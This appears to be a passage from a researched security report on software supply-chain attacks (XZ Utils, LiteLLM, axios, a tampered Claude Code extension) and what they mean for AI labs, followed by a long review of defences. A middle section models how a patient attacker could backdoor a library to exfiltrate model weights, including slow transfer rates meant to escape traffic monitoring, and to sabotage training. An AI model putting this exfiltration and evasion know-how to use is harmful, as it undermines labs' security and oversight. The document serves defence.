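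In the oldest of the well-documented cases, the attacker didn't need to earn anyone's trust. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who installed the Linux test version of PyTorch with pip, the standard Python installer, received a malicious dependency. Someone had registered it on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, under the same name as a genuine package in PyTorch's own collection, and pip installed the public copy instead.

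The fake package could send out a machine's environment variables (settings that often contain passwords and keys), its SSH keys, and the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory. It skipped any file of 99,999 bytes or more. According to PyTorch, the malicious program ran only if the user's own code loaded the package, and users of the stable version were not affected.

On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. They were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The code searched for SSH keys, database passwords, and credentials for cloud services and Kubernetes. The LiteLLM team believes the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner it had been running to check its own software. Docker also had to remove compromised Trivy images that month.

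FutureSearch, the company that first reported the compromise to PyPI, describes what followed in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Within hours, the owner's account had closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of bots were flooding the discussion. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attacker controlled the owner's account. The bots made the warning harder to find, whereas the few false accounts at XZ Utils had tried to make a demand look popular.

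Forty minutes was long enough to affect companies that supply the largest labs. Mercor, which provides training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the attack on LiteLLM. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of its data, including source code. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that nobody had yet explained how the gang got the data, and Mercor did not answer questions about the claim. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

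A week after the LiteLLM attack, an automated job at OpenAI downloaded a malicious version of axios. The bad versions were available for only three hours, but Hackread's *OpenAI Rotates macOS Certificates Following Axios Supply Chain Breach* puts the first infection 89 seconds after their release. The job was part of signing OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT, and had access to the signing certificate. An attacker with that certificate could have made malicious programs look like OpenAI's own.

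OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes from the timing and order of the steps that the attacker probably did not get the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. The company blamed a configuration error: the job used a label that can point to different code over time instead of an exact version, and it had no rule against installing packages that were only minutes old.

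OpenAI was still introducing such rules six weeks later, when a self-spreading attack came through TanStack, another collection of JavaScript packages. The malware reached two employees' devices that did not yet have the new settings, and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories they could open. Some of those repositories also contained signing certificates, so OpenAI replaced its certificates a second time. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that the attacker reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property.

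The same attack infected a developer's device at another lab, the French AI company Mistral, and published malicious versions of the packages that Mistral's customers use to connect to its models. Each version was available for about three hours on the night of 11 May. The JavaScript versions did not work because they referred to a file that did not exist. Mistral (2026) found no impact on its own infrastructure.

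### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, an attacker replaced copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. The replacements were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and at most 5,000 users received one.

The malicious code started as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's SSH key to the user's account and opened an outgoing connection through which the attacker could try to log in. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. The names would have shown the attacker which computers were worth returning to. A programming mistake kept the code from turning on remote logins on many Macs. Cursor's *Security notice* adds that the attempt would have failed on most Macs and Windows machines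 anyway, because the extension lacked administrator rights.

The attacker put the malicious version of the Claude Code extension directly on the servers that store copies of extensions for Cursor's users. Anthropic did not publish it. Cursor's investigation found that the malware was never on Open VSX, the public marketplace from which Cursor takes its extensions. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) at first reported that it was, but the site soon updated the article with a security researcher's objection.

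Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from 13 November, explains how the attacker got that far. The attacker started with a storage key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company it used for training and running models, and that Fireworks had exposed. The key gave access to a collection of coding-agent records, mostly from 2025, which Cursor was permitted to use as training data. A few of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's business tools and found the credential for the marketplace servers there.

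So the training data was a source of passwords. The attacker did not have to wait for access, because the credentials had been in old records for months.

| Incident | How long the bad version was available | How it got there | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch test version, December 2022 | Up to six days | Someone registered the name of a dependency on PyPI | Could take keys and small files |
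| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | Probably through stolen publishing credentials | Mercor confirmed a related breach |
| axios, March 2026 | About three hours | Through a stolen maintainer account | OpenAI replaced a signing certificate |
| Mistral's packages, May 2026 | About three hours each | Through an infected developer's device | The JavaScript versions did not work |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | About 11 hours | Through a stolen Cursor credential | At most 5,000 users received it |

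Nobody has publicly documented an attacker earning a maintainer's role in an AI package through long service and then abusing it. In all five cases, the attackers stole access or used a deceptive name, and they acted quickly once they were in. The closest case is XZ Utils, which is part of the Linux systems that AI software runs on, though nothing suggests that its attacker was interested in AI labs. The lack of a known case is only weakly reassuring, because a successful infiltration would be hard to detect.

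### One backdoored library in an isolated cluster

Suppose a lab keeps its best model on a cluster with no internet connection. An attacker spends two years becoming a maintainer of a small library that the lab's serving software loads, then publishes a version with a backdoor.

The backdoored library can still reach the isolated cluster because the cluster needs updates, and the lab installs them by copying approved packages into an internal store. The backdoored version has a valid signature from the right maintainer. The attacker can't choose when it is installed, and may not even know that this lab uses the library.

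The code's reach then depends on the program it runs in. A tool that monitors disk space has no model weights in its memory, so the attacker would need a further flaw, or unusually broad permissions, to reach the model. In the serving software, the code shares memory with the weights, much as liblzma shared memory with sshd. Even there it may find only part of the model, because labs commonly split large models across many processors.

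The payload also has to work on a system its author has never seen. Tan learned about the faults in version 5.6.0 because Red Hat's testers reported them. A lab that saw odd crashes in its cluster might keep them to itself, and the attacker then wouldn't know what to fix. But an engineer there might also report the crashes to the library's maintainer, who could be the attacker.

A backdoor like the one in XZ Utils would be useless here on its own, because it was triggered when someone connected from outside with the right key, and nobody outside can connect to this cluster. It would become useful if the attacker already controlled a computer on the lab's internal network, perhaps through an employee's stolen credentials. A quick theft like those of 2026 could therefore get an attacker into the internal network, and a backdoor planted through slow infiltration could then get them into the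 cluster.

The attacker still has to get the files out. RAND notes that frontier models take up terabytes and expects them to grow, which makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent. The false PyTorch package could take only about 100 megabytes from a user's home directory. Even if it had been able to split up large files, moving one terabyte would have taken about 10,000 thefts of that size.

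A patient attacker might copy the weights slowly instead. The table gives the average speed needed to move one terabyte.

| Time taken | Speed needed |
|---|---|
| One day | 93 megabits per second |
| One month | 3 megabits per second |
| 28 months | 0.11 megabits per second |

The last figure is only about twice the speed of an old dial-up modem, so it would be hard to notice among a busy company's traffic. It would be easier to notice on an isolated cluster, which should have very little outgoing traffic. Copying would also take 28 months, on top of the 28 months spent earning trust. At the 2 per cent monthly risk assumed earlier, the attacker's chance of surviving both periods is just under one in three, and copying is surely the more dangerous of the two. By the end, the AI model would be more than two years old, if the lab had not already deleted it.

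Complete isolation is also rare because, as RAND points out, most commercial models must be available online. Their answers have to leave the cluster, which gives an attacker at least a narrow way out. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. If Lapsus$ really took four terabytes from Mercor, a thief has also moved files of about the right size out of an AI company's systems, though not out of an isolated cluster.

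### Sabotage and stolen keys need less

An attacker could damage a model without getting any data out of the lab. Malicious code in a training framework could introduce small errors into the calculations, or corrupt the saved copies that engineers use to restart an interrupted run. A rival could benefit from the resulting delay.

Sabotaging a lab well is harder than it sounds. The lab would notice severe damage, go back to an earlier copy, and look for the cause. Subtle damage requires some knowledge of how the lab trains its models, which is mostly secret. The attacker also couldn't tell whether the sabotage had worked, because even if the next model came out late or disappointing, there could be other reasons.

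RAND's 2024 study covers the theft of model weights and calls protecting a model's integrity important but outside its scope. A lab could therefore follow its advice on theft closely and still be vulnerable to a library that changes results.

Credentials are the easiest thing to take. A key is usually a few hundred or a few thousand bytes long, so it fits into almost any outgoing message, and an attacker can find one on a laptop without access to a cluster. In the Cursor case, a chain of keys led as far as an extension marketplace, but not to a model.

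Training methods also take little data to describe. RAND observes that a model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, is much easier to steal than the weights and harder to secure, because an engineer can memorize it and more people need to know it. This is probably why Meta reacted so strongly to the breach at Mercor. A supplier may know a good deal about how a lab trains its models without having any weights.

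An attacker who wants only credentials has little reason to do two years of honest work, since the attackers of 2026 got them in hours. But patience becomes more useful to an attacker as labs get better at blocking hasty releases, because the faster methods stop working.

### What RAND recommends and what labs do

RAND pairs its five attacker levels with five security levels, each meant to stop attackers at the matching level. At Security Level 3, it recommends that labs put a model's weights behind interfaces that resist copying, because most programs that use the model need its answers but not its complete weights. A malicious library in one of these programs could then query the model like any other user, but could not copy it. The measure protects less against a malicious library in the software that loads the weights, because that software is behind the interface.

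For the highest level, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings designed from the start to run trained models securely, even against attacks by the most advanced states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connected by data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, and by communication rules mathematically proven to be correct. Each component has only the features it needs.

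The backdoored library from the example would meet obstacles at nearly every step in such a centre. The software would have fewer features and so load fewer small libraries, and code in one part of the centre would have trouble reaching weights in another. The software is also fixed, so a maintainer who turned malicious after the centre opened could not send it a new version. But a backdoor already in the original software would stay, and the operators would find that software harder to replace.

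RAND's researchers think operators could build these centres today with proven technologies, and they recommend starting on detailed designs and prototypes. They also accept that fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make the centres unsuitable for most purposes. For example, a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks would find them very inconvenient. The researchers suggest using them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

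OpenAI's measures are more ordinary. After the axios attack, it sped up work to protect the credentials in its build systems, make its package managers refuse very new releases, and check the provenance of new packages (the record of where they came from and how they were built). The two devices that the TanStack attack reached did not yet have some of these protections. Refusing new releases gives other people time to find a problem, which helps most when they find it within hours, but the backdoored XZ Utils had been public for almost five weeks when Freund published his warning.

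Suppliers have made changes too. LiteLLM paused its releases, hired outside investigators, and moved to a build system with isolated environments. It also compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the public code and found that they matched. Cursor limited where its credentials can be used and now automatically searches its repositories for passwords. It says the attacker never reached the separate system it uses to ship its editor.

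These steps mostly protect laptops, build systems and finished models. Training is harder to secure because researchers change their code constantly and often want the newest version of a framework. RAND's secure centres are only for models that have finished training, so they would not stop a malicious library from altering the weights before the model arrives.

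## Which defences hold against an attacker who waits

A lab that refuses releases less than a week old can stop an attacker who needs a result within days. The people behind Jia Tan had already waited more than two years, and another week would have cost them about $600 at the middle estimate of their persistence cost. Waiting would not have helped them pass a passport check with a false passport.

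This suggests testing every defence by whether it weakens as the attacker spends more calendar time. The table applies the test to defences based on judging people, checking software or limiting damage. The last column gives each defence's probable effect on the XZ operation, which is a judgement because nobody can rerun the operation.

| Defence | Does waiting weaken it? | Probable effect on XZ |
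|---|---|---|
| Seniority | Yes | None, because Tan earned it |
| Identity check | No | A serious obstacle for a gang, a small one for a state |
| Second reviewer | Somewhat | Might have questioned the test files, but would not have seen the tarball |
| Paid maintainers | No | Might have left no vacancy for Tan |
| Monitoring of contributors | Yes | Weak warnings that look clearer in hindsight |
| Signatures | Yes | None, because Tan's were genuine |
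| Comparing tarball and repository | No | Would have shown the altered helper among many harmless differences |
| Building from the repository | No | Would have left out the trigger |
| Rebuilding from the same tarball | No | None, because the results would have matched |
| Comparing builds from tarball and repository | No | Would have exposed the backdoor under Debian or Fedora conditions |
| Seven-day delay | Yes | None, because it was 26 days too short |
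| Fewer dependencies | No | Would have closed the route into sshd |
| Process isolation | No | Would have kept the payload out of sshd's memory |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Depends on the limit | Little, because the attacker connects from outside |

### Judging people

Most projects give more rights to people who have done more work. Lins and colleagues, who in April 2024 assessed possible defences against each stage of the attack, compare this with proof of stake, a rule in some cryptocurrencies that gives more influence to people who hold more of the currency. That rule relies on no attacker being able to afford a majority. In a small software project, a few determined people can easily do more work than one volunteer, so a patient attacker can gain more rights by doing the work.

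The same researchers describe an opposite approach at Tor, an anonymity network. A few servers decide by majority vote which machines belong to the network. The people who run these servers are known personally to the Tor community. If nine people ran them, an attacker would have to become or corrupt five. That is much harder than becoming one maintainer, but a library with a single tired volunteer has no community from which to choose nine people.

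Projects could also demand proof of identity when they promote someone to maintainer. Lins and colleagues point to the European Union's eIDAS regulation, which already lets people prove who they are online and across borders. Waiting does not help an attacker pass such a check, but an attacker could steal an identity, deceive the authority that issues it, or pay or threaten a real person to lend theirs. A state can give its own employee genuine identity documents. The check would have hindered a small gang far more than an intelligence agency, and the best guess is that an agency or its contractor was behind the XZ backdoor.

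A verified name would at least make prosecution possible. Lins and colleagues ask whether courts should treat planting a backdoor in critical software as a crime even if nobody uses it. They accept that such laws rarely reach intelligence services, so the threat of prosecution would again mainly deter attackers with less protection.

Identity checks would drive away some honest people. Maintainers of privacy tools may face repression if a hostile government learns their names. Practitioners disagreed about the trade-off at a July 2025 meeting of 12 people from six US government agencies. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion without naming the speakers. Some favoured trusting nobody by default, and reported that certain organisations check the identity of every open-source maintainer whose work they use. Others replied that open source offers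 a different kind of evidence, because users can inspect the work even though they may not know the person who did it. Buyers of commercial software know the vendor but can't see the work.

XZ weakens that reply, since Tan's visible work was good. But checking the identity of everyone who corrects a manual would drive contributors away for little benefit. Identity checks make more sense for the few people who can publish releases of software that runs with full privileges, and a trusted body could confirm their names without publishing them.

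Requiring a second reviewer is a more familiar safeguard, and GitHub can enforce it by blocking a change until another person approves it. In February 2024 that person would have been Lasse Collin, who would have seen a trusted colleague add two unreadable test files to a directory full of them. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, the Debian developer Kekalainen thinks another XZ developer might have noticed that Tan added test data without any test code. But the project's test program automatically tries every file in the directory, so the missing code was less suspicious than it sounds. Collin's approval also would not have covered the altered build script, which Tan added to the tarball separately.

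Reviewers also get used to their colleagues, so their scrutiny tends to weaken over the years. An attacker could also control the second reviewer. Two personas can earn trust at the same time, so this would add little calendar time. The second persona would add about $73,000 to the cost at the middle estimate, and far less if AI agents did most of the work.

For a project with one active maintainer, a rule that requires two people may stop all progress. Larger projects may not get the review they appear to have. One participant in the government meeting said that in a project with 100 maintainers, some of the other 99 should be looking at each change, but nobody is. Shared reviews might ease the burden. Lins and colleagues mention Cargo Vet, a tool that checks a project's dependencies against audits by people the project trusts, so one careful reading can serve many users.

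Paying maintainers deals with the problem earlier. Collin needed help because he was doing unpaid work while unwell. According to Lins and colleagues, maintainers with secure incomes have more time for review, are less likely to hand sensitive tasks to people they can't fully trust, and cost more to bribe. They also suggest that companies lend developers to a project when its workload is high. These defences don't weaken while an attacker waits, provided the funding continues. But the money would have to go to the right person, and a sponsor looking for the most active XZ developer in 2023 might well have paid Tan.

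At the $60 an hour assumed earlier for the persona's work, a half-time maintainer costs about $62,000 a year. Funding one for each of 300 packages would cost almost $19 million a year, which is a lot for one company but little if split among all the companies that use the packages. Money doesn't solve everything, though. Participants in the government meeting pointed out that some small projects may not want to adopt security practices at all.

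### Watching how contributors behave

A project could look for changes in what contributors do, rather than checking who they are. Welsh and colleagues gathered XZ's commits, GitHub issues and mailing-list messages from 2008 to 2025. They examined the size of Tan's changes, Tan's writing style, commit times, the tone of conversations, and centrality, which measures how important a person is in a network linking developers to the files they change.

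Tan's changes were largest around the time the backdoor went in, and Tan's centrality peaked at similar times. Some malicious commits also came at unusual hours. But every volunteer who takes over a project becomes more central to it, and the researchers note that Tan had occasionally sent harmless code at odd hours too. They argue that several weak signals together might justify a closer look.

The proposed system would watch for social and technical measures that change together, select the files that the person had influenced most, trace which other software depends on them, and test those files intensively. It would not accuse anyone, which is sensible because the evidence is weak and testing a file harms nobody's reputation. In the XZ case, though, testers who looked only at the repository would have found test files that did nothing by themselves.

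The paper is a proposal based on one known attack. Its comparisons are mostly with Collin, an established maintainer, so they don't show how many honest newcomers the system would flag. Suppose one newcomer in 10,000 is an attacker, and a system catches 90% of attackers but also flags 1% of honest newcomers. Among 100,000 newcomers, it would catch nine attackers and flag about 1,000 innocent people, so volunteers would have to investigate more than a hundred colleagues for each attacker they found.

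Waiting also helps an attacker evade thresholds. Welsh and colleagues would set theirs by observing normal behaviour, and by 2024 Tan's own habits were a large part of what was normal for XZ. An attacker who knows the thresholds can also split a large change into small ones and spread them over a year.

Participants in the government meeting discussed tools that measure a project's health instead, such as OpenSSF Scorecard. These could have drawn attention to Collin's overwork before Tan arrived, without casting suspicion on anyone. But once Tan was answering questions and preparing releases, the project would probably have looked healthier.

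### Why a valid signature was not enough

When Kekalainen checked the signature on a later XZ release, the software reported a good signature from Collin but warned that it could not confirm whose key it was. A careful user would then look up the key's owner, for example on the project's website.

A user who checked the signatures on Tan's releases would have found nothing wrong, because the signatures were genuine. Signatures protect against outsiders, but Tan had waited long enough to become a maintainer.

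Several other measures have the same limit. Hardware login keys make a maintainer's account harder to steal. Lins and colleagues also recommend transparency logs, public records of every signed release, where maintainers can spot releases they didn't make. Such a log might have alerted the owners of the packages that attackers hijacked in 2026, but it would not have alerted Tan to anything wrong in the XZ case, because Tan had made the release.

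Signed provenance goes further because it records which source and build process produced a file. If distributions had accepted only tarballs a build server had made from the public repository, Tan would have had to put the altered helper in the repository too. That would have removed a hiding place, but provenance doesn't show whether the source is harmless.

### Comparing the tarball with the repository

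Finding what Tan hid by comparing the release tarball with the repository is hard, because even an honest release can differ a lot from its repository. Kekalainen shows that the tarball for XZ 5.8.1, an honest release from April 2025, contains dozens of files that are not in the repository, including a configuration script of more than 26,000 lines.

Such differences usually have good reasons. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, cites Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of the download tool curl, who regards them as a useful feature. A developer had proposed an automatic comparison for NixOS, the Linux distribution Malka works on, but Malka thinks it would raise too many false alarms.

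Kekalainen asked whether a diligent Debian packager could reasonably have found the backdoor with the best available tools, and concluded that they could not. The altered helper's version number was suspiciously high, 30 instead of the genuine file's 3, but hardly anyone would know that. Participants in the government meeting thought reviewers are fairly good at recognising deliberately obscure code, even when they can't decode it. That skill works poorly on build scripts of this kind, because legitimate ones are obscure too.

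Comparing a release tarball with its source repository still works against an attacker who waits, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's track record. However, people have to read through many harmless differences. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects let a server generate their tarballs by a public procedure, and that GitHub mark manually uploaded files as less trustworthy. The database project PostgreSQL has made its tarballs reproducible, so anyone can regenerate the archive and check that it matches.

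Distributions could also ignore the maintainer's tarball and build from the repository. This would have stopped the XZ backdoor as Tan designed it, because the repository never contained the trigger. One obstacle is that NixOS needs a tool called Autoconf to build XZ from the repository, but it needs XZ to build Autoconf. The tarball avoids this problem because it already contains the files that Autoconf would generate. NixOS therefore used Tan's tarball, even though its developers usually prefer GitHub's automatic archives.

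### What reproducible builds could have caught

Reproducible builds could not have exposed the backdoor if every machine built from Tan's tarball, because each would have produced the same malicious library.

Malka proposes building XZ from two different sources. NixOS would first have to build it from the maintainer's tarball. Once it had the necessary tools, it would build XZ again from GitHub's automatic archive and compare the two libraries. The extra files in an honest tarball don't normally change the finished program, so this comparison avoids most of the false alarms.

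Malka tried this on the backdoored version, and the two libraries were identical because the hidden script stops unless it detects a Debian or RPM package build. When Malka changed a setting to make the build look like an RPM build, the libraries differed, and the one from the tarball was about 48 kilobytes larger.

The experiment shows that the method works, but as Malka admits in a footnote, NixOS would not have found the backdoor by using it. Debian or Fedora would have had a better chance, because their ordinary builds met the script's conditions. A distribution that adopts the check should therefore run it under the same conditions as its real builds, or an attacker can evade it.

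The check needs software that compiles identically each time. Malka rebuilt the basic NixOS packages from 17 dates between 2017 and 2023, and XZ passed every time. On 12 of those dates, one or two other packages failed, but they were usually the same ones, so a distribution could leave them out. The suspect copy of XZ helps build the second copy, so it could in principle corrupt that copy to make the two match, though Malka considers such an attack extremely complex.

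Patience alone would not defeat a comparison between a build from the release tarball and one from the repository. But if Tan had put the whole backdoor in the repository, both builds would have contained it, and Freund thought nobody would have noticed it there either.

Lins and colleagues also propose that projects store the commands that generate their test files instead of the finished files, which would make it harder to hide malicious code in a repository. Tan would have had to publish the program that supposedly made the replacement test files of March 2024 from random data, and anyone could have run it to check. The rule would be awkward for XZ, which has many old test files that people made by hand.

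An attacker could respond by planting an ordinary-looking programming error. Participants in the government meeting observed that someone could copy a textbook example of a known weakness and later call it a mistake. Lins and colleagues use the word "bugdoor" for a backdoor that can be excused this way. A bugdoor would pass every comparison of builds, but the attacker would lose the advantage of a private key, because anyone who found the error could use it.

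### Asking people to certify software

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that people and AI coding agents assemble important software only from modules that experts have approved. A module would first go through automatic checks of its dependencies and provenance. Human reviewers would then read its sensitive parts, testers would run the module in an isolated environment, and the repository would publish it with a rating.

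The paper claims that its proposal, which includes an isolated test run and human review, would prevent another XZ backdoor, partly because no single maintainer would have the final word. The test run would probably have helped less than the paper suggests, because XZ compressed files correctly and its payload stayed inactive outside sshd. Human review might have worked if the reviewers had been willing to ask for the source of every test file.

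According to the proposal, nobody yet knows how to do such reviews for thousands of modules. A repository of 1,000 modules, each with four releases a year, would need about 38 full-time reviewers if each release took 20 hours to review. A patient attacker could also apply to become one of them. Certification holds against such an attacker only if the repository chooses its reviewers by something harder to earn than a long record of helpful work.

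### A seven-day delay

Many recent attacks would have failed if users had waited a week to install new releases. William Woodruff, a security engineer, argued in November 2025 for "cooldowns", a minimum age that a release must reach before systems install it automatically. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *package managers need to cool down* that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined lasted less than a week. Attackers might hold stolen access for weeks or months, but they were usually caught soon after publishing something.

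GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains why Dependabot, a service that proposes updates to a project's dependencies, now waits three days by default. GitHub based this delay on a review of 21 well-known incidents between 2018 and 2026, many of which ended within hours.

| Attack | How long the bad version was public | Three-day delay | Seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 2026 | About 40 minutes | Enough | Enough |
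| axios, 2026 | About three hours | Enough | Enough |
| PyTorch test version, 2022 | Up to six days | Too short | Enough |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0, 2024 | 33 days until discovery | Too short | Too short |

Someone who waited seven days after each release would have installed XZ 5.6.0 on 2 March, 26 days before Freund discovered the backdoor. The repaired version, 5.6.1, still contained the backdoor and came out on 9 March, so they would have installed it on 16 March, 12 days before the discovery.

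A delay of five weeks would have protected one careful company, but only because others adopted the release sooner. Freund found the backdoor because Debian's unstable edition had adopted the release after two days. If Debian had also waited five weeks, the backdoor would not have been on his test machine in late March. Companies that scan new releases can find crude malware without using the package, but none of their scanners found this backdoor.

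A malicious maintainer runs some risk of exposure with each extra week in public, so a participant in the forum discussion *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* slightly overstated the case in saying that such an attacker has an "unbounded window of opportunity". If other people use the release and the chance of discovery is 20 per cent a month, a seven-day delay would reduce the attacker's chance of reaching the users who wait by about 5 per cent, and a 60-day delay would reduce it by 36 per cent.

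In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) objects that waiting also delays bug fixes and security patches, which users often need sooner. A project could exempt urgent security fixes from the wait, but a malicious maintainer could then label a release as an urgent security fix. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a package's age is a poor substitute for evidence that it is safe. Sonatype sells security tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the XZ case supports it.

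Woodruff wrote that cooldowns "won't stop all attackers" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *21st November 2025*). A few days' delay is a small burden and stops most of the quick attacks, so it is worth having, but it shouldn't count as protection against a patient attacker like Tan.

### Limiting what a bad library can do

Even if people and checks both fail, defenders can keep a compromised library from reaching anything valuable. The simplest method is to remove dependencies. Ubuntu's removal of libsystemd from sshd and OpenSSH's built-in notification function closed the route the XZ attacker had used. Neither change required anyone to judge whether Tan was trustworthy, and the route stays closed however long an attacker waits, unless a developer adds the dependency again.

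However, somebody has to replace what a removed library did. Lins and colleagues warn that stricter rules about which libraries a company may use could force it to write components from scratch, and its own programmers also make mistakes. Removing a library from one program also leaves it in the others. The programs that install Debian and Red Hat packages still use XZ's compression format, and these programs run with full rights over the machine.

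A program that must use a library can run it in a separate process with few rights. After researchers found serious flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that plays media, Google moved the code that decodes video and sound into tightly restricted processes. Web browsers are divided in a similar way. If liblzma had run in its own process, the payload could not have replaced a function in sshd's memory.

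Nobody would have built such a barrier for sshd, because almost nobody knew that it loaded liblzma. Where developers do know about a dependency, Lins and colleagues expect the loss of speed to be tolerable. They see the programming effort as the bigger obstacle, because each existing example needed a custom design, and they call for tools that automate more of the work.

Isolation also can't guarantee that the library's output is correct. A malicious decompression library in an isolated process could still return an altered file. The barrier must belong to the program that uses the library or to the operating system, because a malicious maintainer can disable one that belongs to the library. Tan sabotaged XZ's own Landlock sandbox by adding a full stop to the code that checked for Landlock support during the build.

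Restrictions on outgoing connections work well against malware that collects passwords and sends them to its owner, as the malicious LiteLLM versions did. These restrictions would have done little against the XZ backdoor, because its owner would have connected to the server from outside and could have logged in and copied files over the same connection. Administrators could have reduced that danger by accepting remote logins only from a private network.

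A daily limit on outgoing data gives less protection the longer an attacker is willing to wait. If a lab lets a server send out one gigabyte a day, an attacker could copy a terabyte of model weights in 1,000 days, about as long as the XZ operation took. A short list of permitted destinations doesn't weaken with time, unless the attacker controls one of them. A lab that needs a limit on volume should also keep a running total over months.

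### What has changed since XZ

Distributions and users can apply most of the defences that work best against an attacker who waits. This helps because upstream volunteers have the least time to spare. For example, a distribution can compare two builds of XZ without asking Collin to do anything.

Przymus and Durieux report that XZ has since 2024 gained a second main maintainer, a long-standing contributor to both XZ and the Gentoo distribution. This person's record rests partly on time served, as Tan's did, but the Gentoo community can vouch for some of it. Malka has proposed the double build of XZ to the NixOS developers and thinks they should extend it to other basic packages.

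Debian still takes XZ from a maintainer's tarball, which Collin now signs. According to Kekalainen, 93 per cent of Debian's source packages had a repository on its shared development site in late 2025. Debian did not require one, however, and important packages such as Bash had none. Packagers could also upload a version without recording it in the repository, and did so surprisingly often. Most of these irregularities are harmless, but they make a malicious one harder to spot. Kekalainen wants Debian's developers to agree on a common workflow and review each other's changes.

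As far as Kekalainen knows, Debian also has no automatic check that the source code it labels as upstream came from upstream. He has found packages where it clearly did not, usually because someone found it easier to make a tarball by hand. He says he might build the checks if he finds a sponsor.
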